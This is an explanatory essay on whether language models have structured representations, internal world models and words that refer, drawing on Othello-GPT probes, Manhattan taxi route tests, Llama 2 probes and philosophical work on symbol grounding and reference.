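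It is also unclear what a human-like result would be. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), whose authors also worked on the 2024 study, points to a 2003 experiment by Musso and colleagues in which people learned an impossible variant of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian. Bever and colleagues accept that people can master both, but stress that a real language activated Broca's area, a brain region involved in language, while a rule based on word position activated only areas for general problem-solving. According to *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025), children can't acquire rules based on word order alone. The important contrast would then be between an adult solving a puzzle and a child acquiring a language, and learning curves don't show which of these a network resembles.

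This matters a good deal to linguists who want to use networks as models of human learners, but much less to the question of whether a trained language model represents the structure of English. Someone good at ciphers might learn reversed English as easily as ordinary English and know who bit whom in both. Kallini and colleagues found that their models developed "natural, modular solutions" even for the rule that required counting, so a model can learn an unnatural language through an orderly mechanism.

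### Ambiguous chickens

Bever and colleagues also tested comprehension. "The chicken is ready to eat" has two structures, one in which the chicken will eat and another in which somebody will eat the chicken. Asked whether the sentence was ambiguous, ChatGPT interpreted the chicken as the food. When they replaced "chicken" with "children", it found the ambiguity and described it as disturbing. A system that applied a rule of grammar would find two readings in each sentence, because both allow the same two structures. ChatGPT's answer depended on the nouns, which is the kind of piecemeal ability that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought human minds never have. People may also overlook a reading that the context makes unlikely, though they can usually see it once somebody points it out.

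In another test, one sentence said that a white rabbit jumped from behind the bushes, and the next said that "the animal" looked around and ran away. People and ChatGPT both took the animal to be the rabbit. With the sentences in the opposite order, people took the rabbit to be a second animal, but ChatGPT didn't.

These informal tests of a 2023 chatbot didn't count how often it went wrong, so they don't show how current models would do. Asking whether a sentence is ambiguous also tests explicit analysis rather than comprehension. Many people who understand both readings of the chicken sentence couldn't explain the difference in grammatical terms, while a model might explain it perfectly because its training data included an explanation from a linguistics textbook. New sentences with controlled changes, like the rephrased Winograd sentences, provide better evidence.

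### What symbolic behaviour shows about mechanism

If a language model passed every test of this kind, Fodor and Pylyshyn's reasoning would imply that it has internal parts that recombine, since they saw no other explanation for systematic abilities. Griffiths and colleagues reject that inference. They rely on the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves and the steps it takes to solve it. A juggler's throws obey Newton's laws, but the juggler doesn't need to calculate with them. Likewise, a grammar may describe what a speaker or a network does without being represented inside them.

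Griffiths and colleagues apply this mainly to people. Networks without built-in symbols now produce much of the behaviour that once seemed to require them, so that behaviour is no longer good evidence that human thought consists of operations on symbols. Similarly, neither good performance nor occasional lapses can prove whether a language model has structured representations. People have lapses too. For instance, knowledge of the world interferes when either people or language models judge whether an argument is logically valid.

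Behaviour can still rule out some mechanisms. In one study, about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 generated had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shared, and models' new sentences generally obey the rules of syntax. A system that only looked up stored sentences could not do this, however many it stored.

Evidence from inside the models is more direct. Griffiths and colleagues describe research on how a model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". Some components detect the repeated name, some suppress it, and others copy the remaining name, "Mary", into the answer. The copying works largely regardless of the name, as a rule with a variable would, but small changes to the syntax can break the mechanism. In other work, researchers extracted a pattern of activations while a model was giving the opposites of words, inserted it into an unrelated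 context and got the model to produce opposites there too. This shows that the model uses the pattern and that the pattern is reusable, but not that the model builds whole sentences from such patterns. Griffiths and colleagues expect language models to fall somewhere between a network that simply implements a symbol system and one that has nothing like symbols.

Language models therefore probably have some structured representation of language, and the claim that no neural network could have one is certainly too strong. A more defensible criticism is that their grasp of structure is less reliable than a person's and depends more on the particular words. It is uncertain how well this describes the models of 2026, because most of the detailed experiments used GPT-2, BERT or small networks built for the purpose.

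The critics' best evidence is that language models train on far more language than a child ever hears, and that, according to Griffiths and colleagues, models trained on human-sized amounts of text have much less impressive linguistic abilities. Chomsky may therefore be right that children start with something these networks lack, whether a universal grammar or a more general bias, even if the networks eventually acquire much of the same structure.

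## Do language models contain models of the world?

A network can represent who bit whom in a sentence without keeping any record of the situation the sentence describes. Critics say that language models lack such a record, and defenders say that researchers have found one, but they often mean different things. If a story says that Anna left her key in a desk drawer, the weakest claim is that an observer can read the key's location from the model's activations. A stronger claim is that the model uses this information, so changing the right activations could make it continue the story as if the key were in a box. The strongest claim is that the record is coherent, meaning that it would be the same however the story was told and would stay accurate even if something unusual happened, such as Anna's brother moving the desk to another room.

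The term "world model" adds to the confusion because researchers use it for video generators, learned simulators and several other things, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes. The experiments below concern only the internal states of networks that learned by predicting sequences.

### Reading an activation and changing it

The simplest probe is linear, which means that it multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If *h*₁ to *h*ₙ are the activations for a word, the reading is

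*ŷ* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*

To read latitudes, for example, researchers run thousands of place names through the model and choose the weights *w* and the constant *b* that bring the probe's readings as close as possible to the true latitudes. They then test the probe on other places. Suppose a network had only two activations, with values of 3 and −1 for "Paris". A probe with weights 10 and −8 and a constant of 10 would read 30 + 8 + 10 = 48 degrees, close to the true value of about 49.

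A linear probe is too simple to compute much itself, so its success suggests that the information is already in the network's activations. However, the network may not use that information to produce its output. Similarly, an electricity meter can reveal when a family is usually at home, but changing the reading wouldn't change when they come home. Researchers therefore also alter the activations and check whether the output changes.

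### A board that nobody showed to the network

The best-known experiment of this kind used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can therefore change colour many times, and knowing its current colour requires following the whole game.

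Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as C5 or F4, which the network treated as words. Nobody gave it the rules or told it there was a board. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, about a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate was still 0.02%.

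The researchers then trained probes to read whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got more than 20% of the squares wrong and did only slightly better than on an untrained network. A more flexible probe, itself a small neural network, got 1.7% wrong on the trained network and about 26% wrong on the untrained one, so its accuracy depended on something the network had learned in training and not on the probe's flexibility alone.

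*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why the linear probes had failed. Othello-GPT records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. Let *s* be +1 for the current player's disc and −1 for the opponent's, and let *t* be +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. A disc is black when the product *s* × *t* is +1 and white when it is −1, and no weighted sum of *s* and *t* can separate the two cases. When Nanda and his co-workers trained a linear probe to predict "mine" and "yours" instead, it classified 99.6% of squares correctly.

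Both groups also tested whether changing the network's activations would change its predictions. Li and colleagues took a partial game and altered the activations until the probe showed one disc as the other colour, which changes the set of legal moves. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 cases, the network made an average of 0.12 mistakes per position, whereas its original predictions would have averaged 2.68 mistakes on the altered board. On another 1,000 altered boards, which no legal game could produce and whose answers therefore could not have appeared in the training games, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. Nanda and colleagues got much the same result by simply adding one fixed list of numbers to the activations in each layer.

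This is strong evidence that Othello-GPT uses a record of the board, though it may not use only that. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board did. They suggest that the network also has shortcuts for endgames, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. It must still use the record in endgames, because altering the record changed its predictions there too.

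### Places and dates in Llama 2

Othello-GPT has a vocabulary of 60 words and a world of 64 squares, so it may tell us little about models trained on ordinary text. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a map of the real world in the text-only Llama 2 models. They ran almost 40,000 place names through the models, along with places in the United States and New York City, historical figures, works of entertainment and newspaper headlines. They then chose the probe's weights *W* to minimise

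‖*Y* − *AW*‖² + *λ*‖*W*‖²

Each row of *A* holds the activations for one name, and *Y* holds the true coordinates or dates. The first term measures how far the probe's predictions are from the true values. The second penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit accidental features of the names it was trained on.

The results below are for names left out of the probes' training. They are given as *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average.

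| What the probe read | Smallest Llama 2 | Largest Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Location of places in the United States | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Location of places in New York City | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Year a historical figure died | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Year a song, film or book came out | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Date of a newspaper headline | 0.56 | 0.75 |

Real text can therefore supply at least a rough map, as the example of the island's villages suggested. The map is much poorer for New York, where most of the names were of obscure schools, churches and similar places.

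The model might, however, represent only which country each place is in. The probe could then score well by learning a typical latitude and longitude for each country, even if the model contained no information about where the countries are. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by training the probe with one country left out at a time. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is random, the average error for the largest model rose from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe usually put the missing country in the right direction from the others but in the wrong spot. They take this as weak evidence that the model has its own system of coordinates, which the probe learns to translate into latitude and longitude. When they left out whole boroughs of New York, the error was 0.43, close to random.

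The evidence that Llama 2 uses this map is weaker than the evidence for Othello because it consists of a handful of examples rather than 1,000 systematic tests. On prompts such as the name of a song followed by "was written in 19", Gurnee and Tegmark set a single unit in the smallest model to different values, which changed the decade the model predicted. Setting another unit to zero made the model worse at predicting "Europe" in sentences about the continent's oldest cities or tallest volcanoes. A list of coordinates also doesn't model how anything changes, and Gurnee and Tegmark only conjecture that the coordinates belong to a larger causal model.

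### Do different networks find the same structure?

If a representation reflects the world rather than a quirk of one network, other networks should learn a similar one. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. All seven learned the layout of the board and represented it with very similar features.

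In 2024, Minyoung Huh and three co-workers made a bolder proposal, the Platonic representation hypothesis. They argued that networks trained on text and networks trained on images grow more alike as they improve, because sentences and pictures both come from the same world. They tested this with captioned photographs, checking whether the pictures a vision model places closest together have the captions a language model places closest together. Better language models showed more agreement, though it was far from complete.

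This agreement between language and vision models supports the view that text preserves some of the structure that a vision model gets from pictures. But captions record what people chose to mention about a picture, so some of the agreement may reflect those choices. The agreement also does not show that either network uses the shared structure, and it could arise because both learned the same shortcut.

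### Good directions from a bad map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested coherence with a network that gives directions in Manhattan. Each training text named a starting point and a destination from taxi records, then listed the moves between them, such as "north" or "east". The street map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, but the network was given only these texts. After training on shortest routes, it found the shortest route for 97% of new trips. Nearly every turn it predicted was legal, and a linear probe could identify the taxi's current intersection 91% of the time.

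Vafa and colleagues doubted that making legal moves shows much about whether a system has a model of the world. They imagined a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs. A program that ignored the board and picked a column at random would make a legal move in over 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. Testing whether a system can tell two positions apart may require looking many moves ahead.

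Their two tests count a network as allowing a sequence of turns if it gives every turn a probability above 1%. The merging test takes two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. The same streets are available from there whichever way the taxi came, so a network with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after both routes. The distinguishing test takes two different situations and looks for sequences of turns that are possible from one but not the other. For example, a driver might be able to go north, north again and then east from one corner, while the same moves from another corner end at a wall. The network should allow that sequence only from the first corner.

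The researchers trained three networks, one on shortest routes, one on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and one on random wandering. In the last test below, they replaced half of each network's turns with random legal ones and checked whether the taxi still reached its destination by legal moves.

| Training routes | Intersection readable by probe | Merging score | Distinguishing score | Valid trips with 50% detours |
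|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0% |
| Shortest with altered street lengths | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0% |
| Random | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 97% |

The network trained on shortest routes failed with far fewer detours. When the researchers replaced only 1% of its turns, its success rate fell from 99% to 69%. Its training routes averaged about 41 tokens, so roughly a third of the trips would have included a replaced turn (1 − 0.99⁴¹ is about 0.34). About a third of the trips also failed, so a single detour was probably enough to cause failure in most of the trips that had one. A driver with a map would look up a new route from the next corner, but the network seems to have depended on being somewhere a sensible route would take it.

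Vafa and colleagues also tried to reconstruct a street map from the routes produced by the network trained on random wandering. To fit the routes, they had to add streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. When they instead used correct routes with random errors added at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. Occasional random errors by a network with an accurate map therefore can't fully explain the distortions.

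The distinguishing scores are partly unfair to the two networks trained on efficient routes, because those networks learned to predict efficient turns and the test covers all legal ones. Even a perfect predictor of shortest routes would lose points for giving almost no probability to driving around the block. The network trained on true shortest routes scored only 0.10 on the merging test, which is fairer to it because the best route onwards doesn't depend on how the taxi reached the corner.

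The design of the networks may also cause some of the incoherence. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports substantial gains on the taxi task from a network about the size of Vafa's smaller one, but with 48 narrow layers instead of 12 wide ones. Following a taxi through many turns takes many successive steps of calculation, and a deeper network can do more of them. Researchers are also changing what the network has to predict. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), for example, uses the taxi task to test training a network on several future tokens at once.

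Vafa and colleagues ran similar tests on full language models, using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one seating. But when two different sets of clues allowed the same seatings, it often gave different answers about which further statements were still possible, and it scored only 0.21 for merging, which means treating such sets alike. The best of the eight models scored 0.53. These models are now old, and current ones may do better. Still, the result shows that a model can solve every puzzle of a certain kind without treating equivalent situations alike.

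### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the shape of the planets' orbits accurately enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained those orbits with a law of gravity, in which the force between two bodies depends on their masses and the distance between them:

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns something like Newton's law. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, each a sequence of positions at regular intervals. It predicted positions in new solar systems with an *R*² above 0.9999.

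They then trained it further on examples of the force on each planet. If its predictions already depended on the quantities in Newton's law, it should have needed few examples to get the forces right, but it got them badly wrong. The researchers also used a program that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers. On five samples of the network's answers, the program found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When they gave a simple predictor the true masses and distances, the program recovered Newton's law from that predictor's answers every time.

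One objection is that the network didn't need to represent a planet's mass to learn the orbits. The sun pulls a heavier planet harder, but a heavier planet is also harder to move, and the two effects cancel. If *M* is the sun's mass and *m* the planet's, then *ma* = *GMm*/*r*², so the acceleration *a* = *GM*/*r*² doesn't depend on *m*. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by giving the network two true force values from every solar system in the test, after which only the distance varied. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion. This second network's answers fitted a formula in which the force falls off exponentially with distance, which is also wrong.

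A better objection is that the comparison is uneven, because the simple predictor received exactly the right variables while the network had to choose its own. Kepler himself also predicted planetary motion very well without using forces. The study shows that a network can predict almost perfectly without having found the underlying law, but it doesn't rule out that some network could find the law by prediction.

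Vafa and colleagues also gave three 2025 language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) 450 positions of a planet and ten values of the force on it. They asked for the missing values without saying that these were forces. Most of the answers were poor, although Newton's law had surely appeared many times in the models' training data. The test was small, with only five solar systems, and it partly measured whether the models would guess what the numbers stood for.

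### What a competent agent must have learned

*General agents contain world models* (2025), by Jonathan Richens and his colleagues, uses a proof to argue that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model that predicts its environment. Anyone who studied the agent's choices closely enough could extract this model from them.

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, and that the agent can see which state it is in and can eventually get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the chance of each outcome depends only on the current state and action, and does not change over time. Most importantly, the agent must do nearly as well as possible at every goal in a large class, including goals that take many steps.

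The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a sticky door opens on 70% of pushes, and we want to find out whether a robot has learned this. We tell the robot to push the door ten times, closing it again whenever it opens. Before starting, the robot must turn left or right. If it turns left, it succeeds when the door opens at most *k* times. If it turns right, it succeeds when the door opens more than *k* times. When *k* is 6, a good agent turns right, because the chance of more than six openings is 65%. When *k* is 7, it turns left, because the chance of at most seven openings is 62%. By varying *k*, we find that the robot switches at seven out of ten, so its choices reveal an estimate of 0.7.

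If the agent always chooses the better bet, the switching point divided by the number of pushes, *n*, is within 1/*n* of the true probability. We can therefore recover the estimate more precisely with longer goals, and less precisely if the agent is less competent. By repeating this for every state and action, we could reconstruct how the whole environment responds to the agent. This is the kind of predictive model that LeCun says planning requires.

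The theorem shows only that the agent's choices contain the information, not that any activation mirrors the state of the house or that the agent plans by consulting a model. An enormous table of the best action for every goal and situation would satisfy the theorem too. The theorem also doesn't establish that any language model is competent enough for it to apply. The taxi networks trained on efficient routes clearly weren't, since they failed as soon as they had to deal with detours. Their failure is consistent with the theorem, which implies that an agent with a badly wrong model of its environment must fail at some goals.

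A language model also receives only descriptions of the world, never its full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that observe only part of their environment, which is closer to the situation of a language model in a harness.

### How both sets of findings can be true

The taxi network trained on shortest routes shows most clearly that the two sets of findings don't conflict. A probe could read the taxi's location from the network's activations 91% of the time, yet the network scored 0.10 for merging. The probe tests only whether the activations contain the location, while the merging test checks whether the network's predictions depend on the location and destination alone. A network can record both where the taxi is and how it got there, and both can affect its prediction of the next turn. Even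 a successful intervention on the location wouldn't rule this out.

The training data also matters a great deal. Vafa and colleagues ran their merging and distinguishing tests on the two Othello networks that Li and colleagues had trained. The one trained on random games did well on both and played nearly perfectly after forced detours, while the one trained on championship games failed all three tests. Similarly, the taxi network trained on random wandering coped with most detours. Its size can't be the reason, because the network trained on altered street lengths was just as large. It did have about three times as many routes to learn from, but the more likely explanation is that random play reaches all the situations that would expose a faulty model, while experts and efficient drivers avoid most of them.

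A network may also learn only as much of the world as its training task requires. In a 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues further trained a network that had been trained on Othello moves, this time to output the board. It often got some squares wrong, but its incorrect board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one. More generally, they found that networks tended to treat different boards alike when the same moves were legal on both. Distinguishing such boards does little to help a network predict legal moves.

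This partial knowledge is still useful. A transformer trained to identify which colour had more discs on the board reached 75% accuracy without earlier training on Othello moves and 96% with it. Vafa and colleagues stress how far the networks are from using the true board as the basis for new tasks, but their figures show that this transformer learned something about the board from predicting moves that helped it with another task.

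At least some language models contain usable information about the world that nobody put there by hand, so the claim that they have no picture of it is too strong. There is much less support for the claim that they have a single coherent picture that they apply to every task, and the best tests are evidence against it for the networks researchers have examined. Those were mostly small networks or language models from 2024 and earlier. Current models train on far more varied text and go through much more reinforcement learning, which rewards success in situations the text may not cover. Both changes might make their world models more coherent, but we can't tell from the older experiments by how much.

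In the Conference on Philosophy of AI's *Book of Abstracts* (2025), the philosophers Andre Curtis-Trudel and Preston Lennon argue that neither probes nor interventions have uncovered internal states in leading language models with the right content to count as beliefs. They regard this as a gap in the research so far, not as proof that such states are absent. A record of the Othello board that guides only the choice of legal moves seems to fall short of a belief, since a person's beliefs about a board can also affect what she says about the game or whether she resigns.

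Eliot Du Sordet, in the same collection, distinguishes representing an input from representing what caused it. Any system that has only its inputs must infer their causes, and he argues that language models' difficulties with this come at least partly from how people use language, not from the models' lack of a body. For example, people leave out what their readers already know, just as good drivers leave out wrong turns. If Du Sordet is right, a different selection of text could improve a model's picture of the world without a camera. The taxi experiments offer some support, since the network with the best map had no more access to Manhattan than the others and differed only in being trained on descriptions of worse driving.

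## Do a language model's words refer to things?

A word or an internal state refers to something when it is about that thing and not about another that resembles it, as "Paris" is about the city in France. Even a perfectly coherent map of Manhattan inside the taxi network might not refer to Manhattan in particular, because it would fit anything with the same layout, like a street plan without names.

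People can refer to something without understanding it. For example, they sometimes refer to a person about whom they believe nothing true. A language model's words might therefore refer to things even if Browning and LeCun are right that its understanding is shallow.

### Harnad's problem and his solution

Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem, from 1990, is how symbols could have a meaning for the system itself that isn't, in the words of *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022), "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". Harnad compared a system that handles only symbols to a learner with nothing but a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Chinese readers can use the dictionary only because they already know what words in it mean.

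He was criticising symbolic AI, and he thought neural networks could help. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* describes his solution, which uses two kinds of sensory representation. An iconic representation is an analogue copy of what reaches the senses, such as the shape a horse casts on the retina, and it lets a creature judge how similar two inputs are. A categorical representation keeps only the features that distinguish horses from other things, so the creature can recognise a horse and attach a name to it. Once some basic words have meaning in this way, other words can be defined using them. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from the definition "a horse with stripes".

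Harnad therefore doesn't demand direct contact with everything a person talks about. But a model trained only on text lacks even the basic stock.

### The octopus

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument about language models in 2020, with a thought experiment that Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, retells:

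1. Two English speakers, A and B, live stranded on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable.
2. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has no experience of the things A and B write about, but it notices which signals tend to follow which.
3. The octopus breaks the cable and answers A in B's place, sending the kind of thing B would have sent.
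4. A uses "coconut" to talk about coconuts. The octopus has no way of connecting the signal with coconuts, so its replies have no meaning except what A reads into them.
5. A language model trained only on text is in the octopus's position.

Bender and Koller also predicted that A would expose the octopus by asking about objects it had never perceived, for instance how to build a coconut catapult. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) object that language models often give plausible answers to such questions, that a superintelligent octopus should do even better, and that A might therefore never notice the switch.

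This objection removes the testable part of the argument. It leaves the intuition in step 4, that a system could send a suitable message every time and mean nothing by it. That intuition may be right, but supporting it requires an account of what connects a word to a thing.

### Why an accurate map is not enough

Some philosophers answer Bender and Koller by pointing to the structure found inside language models. In a 2021 study that Williams describes, Abdou and colleagues compared the activations that colour words produce in BERT and two similar models with a standard map of how people perceive colours. The match was modest but statistically significant. Words for similar colours, such as "violet" and "purple", tended to produce similar activations. On this view, the octopus's state for "coconut" could be about coconuts because it relates to the octopus's other states as coconuts relate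 to other things.

But structural matches are easy to find. If five of a network's states lie in a row, they match the order of five battles in time, but also the order of five mountains by height or five sisters by age. A richer structure has fewer natural matches, but the mathematician Max Newman pointed out in 1928 that any large enough collection of objects will match a given structure if one is free to choose the relations among them. So a match alone can't determine what a state is about.

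People use "violet" and "purple" in similar sentences, so the pattern of colour words in text resembles the arrangement of colours. Another possible explanation, specific to language models, is therefore that the model's states match the colours only because they match the words. If so, the states could represent facts about English without representing anything about light.

### Five kinds of grounding

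People who argue about grounding often have different things in mind. Coelho Mollo and Millière separate five of them, using the example of the word "dog":

| Kind of grounding | What it connects "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Sensorimotor | A sensory or motor representation, such as an image of a dog |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | The interpretation that two speakers settle on together |
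| Epistemic | Stored information, such as a database entry about dogs |
| Referential | Dogs |

Language models have much relational grounding, and those that can search a database also have epistemic grounding. But linking the word "dog" to an image, another word, a speaker's interpretation or a database entry only links it to another representation, which leaves open what makes that representation about dogs. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that only referential grounding solves Harnad's problem. They think his own solution is incomplete because linking "horse" to a stored image doesn't explain what links the image to horses.

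A defender of Harnad would say that the image came from a horse, through the eye. If so, the causal link to the horse provides the grounding, not the fact that the result is an image. Text also has causal links to horses, though much longer ones. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a device that records everything a person perceives and does from birth. A network that learned to predict such recordings from millions of lives would have as much sensorimotor grounding as anyone could require. Yet, like a language model, it would have learned from records of people's interactions with the world rather than its own.

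### What feedback from raters could add

Coelho Mollo and Millière think an internal state refers to something if it carries information about that thing through some causal chain and has the function of doing so. Having this function makes it possible for the state to misrepresent the thing. Smoke carries information about fire, but it can't misrepresent fire because carrying that information isn't its function. Certain brain cells respond to edges in what the eye sees, and natural selection preserved them for detecting edges, so a cell that responds when no edge is there misrepresents what the eye sees.

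Text-only models meet the causal requirement through the people who wrote the text. Most people have never been near enriched uranium either, but they can think about it because others have told them about it.

The function is harder to establish. Next-token training gives a model the function of predicting text, so an answer is wrong when it differs from the text, whether or not it is true. But many developers also use reinforcement learning with human ratings, which depend partly on truthfulness. "Canberra" earned a better rating than "Sydney" because Canberra is the capital of Australia, so a false answer fails by the standard used to train the model. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, this gives the model the function of stating facts, and its states can refer. They suggest more tentatively that a few examples in a prompt, or training on the moves of a game, could do the same within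 a narrow domain.

They conclude from this that a text-only chatbot trained with feedback may refer to things, while CLIP, a network that learned to match photographs with captions, probably doesn't, because its training included no such standard of truth. The claim about CLIP is hard to accept. A caption usually belongs with a photograph when it correctly describes what was in front of the camera, so success at matching the two also depends, at least partly, on how things were.

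Another problem is that raters reward what they believe. If they all thought Sydney was the capital of Australia, they would reward "Sydney". The model's function might therefore be to write what raters accept rather than what is true, though the two give the same answers wherever the raters are right. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that a state can keep its function despite frequent errors, as when a nervous animal keeps mistaking the wind for a predator. This is true but doesn't settle which of the two functions the model has. A mechanical check on whether code runs avoids the problem, but at most it gives the model a function concerned with programs, and nobody has an equally simple check for statements about coconuts.

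### How to tell a map of the world from a map of words

A rating also applies to a whole answer, so you can't tell from it which internal state refers to what. Williams suggests a way to find out. A structural match can determine what a system's states represent, but only if the system exploits the match. Its processing must respond to the internal structure, and its success must depend on how well that structure fits the thing in question. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but the frog doesn't represent the asteroids, because they have nothing to do with how well it catches flies.

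Some evidence suggests that language models respond to their own internal structure in the right way. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that when models answer questions about capital cities, certain layers add a pattern to the activations that turns "Poland" into "Warsaw". Adding the same pattern to the activations for "China" produced "Beijing". The added pattern had no effect in 37% of cases.

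Whether a model's success depends on the real world is a harder question, because the answer depends on what counts as success. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed to name the capital but has correctly predicted what people write. Williams thinks that the model's training determines which of these is its task. Success means producing probable text if the model was trained only to predict the next token, but it also includes telling the truth if human raters helped train the model.

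Researchers could then test the two possible maps on cases where they differ. For example, "Australia" probably appears with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", the capital. Researchers could adjust a model's activations to fit the real capitals better, then adjust them to fit the word pairings better instead, and see which change improves its answers more. If a model trained only on text predicted text better when its activations fitted the real capitals, that would be good evidence that it uses a map of the world to predict words.

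Chen and colleagues did half of this experiment in 2023. They pushed two models' activations for city names away from the cities' true coordinates, and the models became worse at naming the countries the cities were in. But the researchers didn't do the same for word pairings. They also scored the answers by whether they were true, although neither model had feedback training. Williams therefore concludes only that text-only models could represent real things, and leaves open whether they do.

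### Words that come with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, look for the connection between words and things in the history of the words rather than inside the model. They imagine ants at a picnic leaving tracks that look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", while a logic student called Luke texts the same sentence. Luke has read only one short article about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which made the same claim. The claim is false, because the proof was Kurt Gödel's.

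The ants have said nothing, while Luke has said something false about Peano. If his beliefs determined whom he referred to, he would have referred to Gödel and said something true, because the only informative thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel. His message is about Peano because he got the name from other people, who got it from others, in a chain that leads back to Peano.

The argument comes from the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. Putnam noted that many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but they still say something false when they call an elm a "beech". This is a problem for Harnad's solution, because a person's basic stock of words may not be enough to define "elm" in a way that excludes beeches. Putnam also imagined a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew any chemistry, people on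 both planets would have had the same beliefs about what they called "water", but they would have been talking about different liquids. So two identical maps can be maps of different things because they have different origins.

Suppose that a language model learns from the article Luke read and writes the same false sentence. Bender and Koller would say that the form of the words doesn't determine what they refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen agree, but reply that the model's training text is more than form, because people had already used its words to refer to things. These words may keep their reference when the model uses them, just as "Peano" did when Luke used it.

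The answer then depends on whether the model is enough like Luke to count as part of the community that uses the name. One might object that a model has no intentions, whereas Luke intends to use "Peano" as other people do. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that belonging to the community can't require explicit thoughts about reference, since small children refer to things without having any. It might require an implicit intention to go along with others, and they leave open whether a model can have one. They also mention Lederman and Mahowald, who think that language models' words refer even though the models don't belong to our speech communities. In any case, a word can refer even if the system that produced it isn't referring to anything. For example, the word "Peano" in a printed encyclopaedia refers to Peano, although the encyclopaedia has no intentions.

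If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, a model's words could refer without any feedback from raters. Their view is compatible with those of Coelho Mollo and Millière and of Williams, who are mainly concerned with internal states. But it makes reference a much smaller achievement than it seemed, because Luke refers to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him.

### A city known only by report

Floridi and colleagues reject all such arguments. They hold that inheriting grounding is not the same as having it, and that a language model benefits from grounding without being able to ground words itself. We can test this claim on a person who has only inherited the connection between a word and a thing. Suppose Ruth has never left Wales and knows of Ulaanbaatar only from a newspaper article that called it a very cold capital city.

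Floridi and colleagues accept that reading can connect someone to Paris, so they can't deny that Ruth's word refers to Ulaanbaatar. They therefore need to find something relevant to reference that Ruth has and the model lacks.

Ruth has seen other cities and has been cold, which helps her understand the article. But these experiences don't connect her to Ulaanbaatar in particular, since "a very cold capital city" is also true of Astana. If the newspaper had confused the two cities, she would have a false belief about Ulaanbaatar, not a true one about Astana. As with Luke, the history of the name determines which city her belief is about.

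Ruth could also fly to Mongolia and look, but reference doesn't require this, since people refer to Julius Caesar and nobody can go and look at him. Nor does it require that she can be asked to justify what she says, since a gossip who never justifies anything still talks about his neighbours.

A critic could say that each of these matters only in combination with the others, or that Ruth must have perceived something, even if not Ulaanbaatar. Mandelkern and Linzen try to answer this objection with their last example. Izzy has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth, and his only contact with the world is a screen that shows text and lets him reply. He learns to write sentences such as "Get me out of here!", and most people would presumably say that he can refer to Peano. But Izzy is a human being who wants to get out. We may be willing to say that he refers because we are sure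 he has a mind, and whether language models have minds is part of the dispute.

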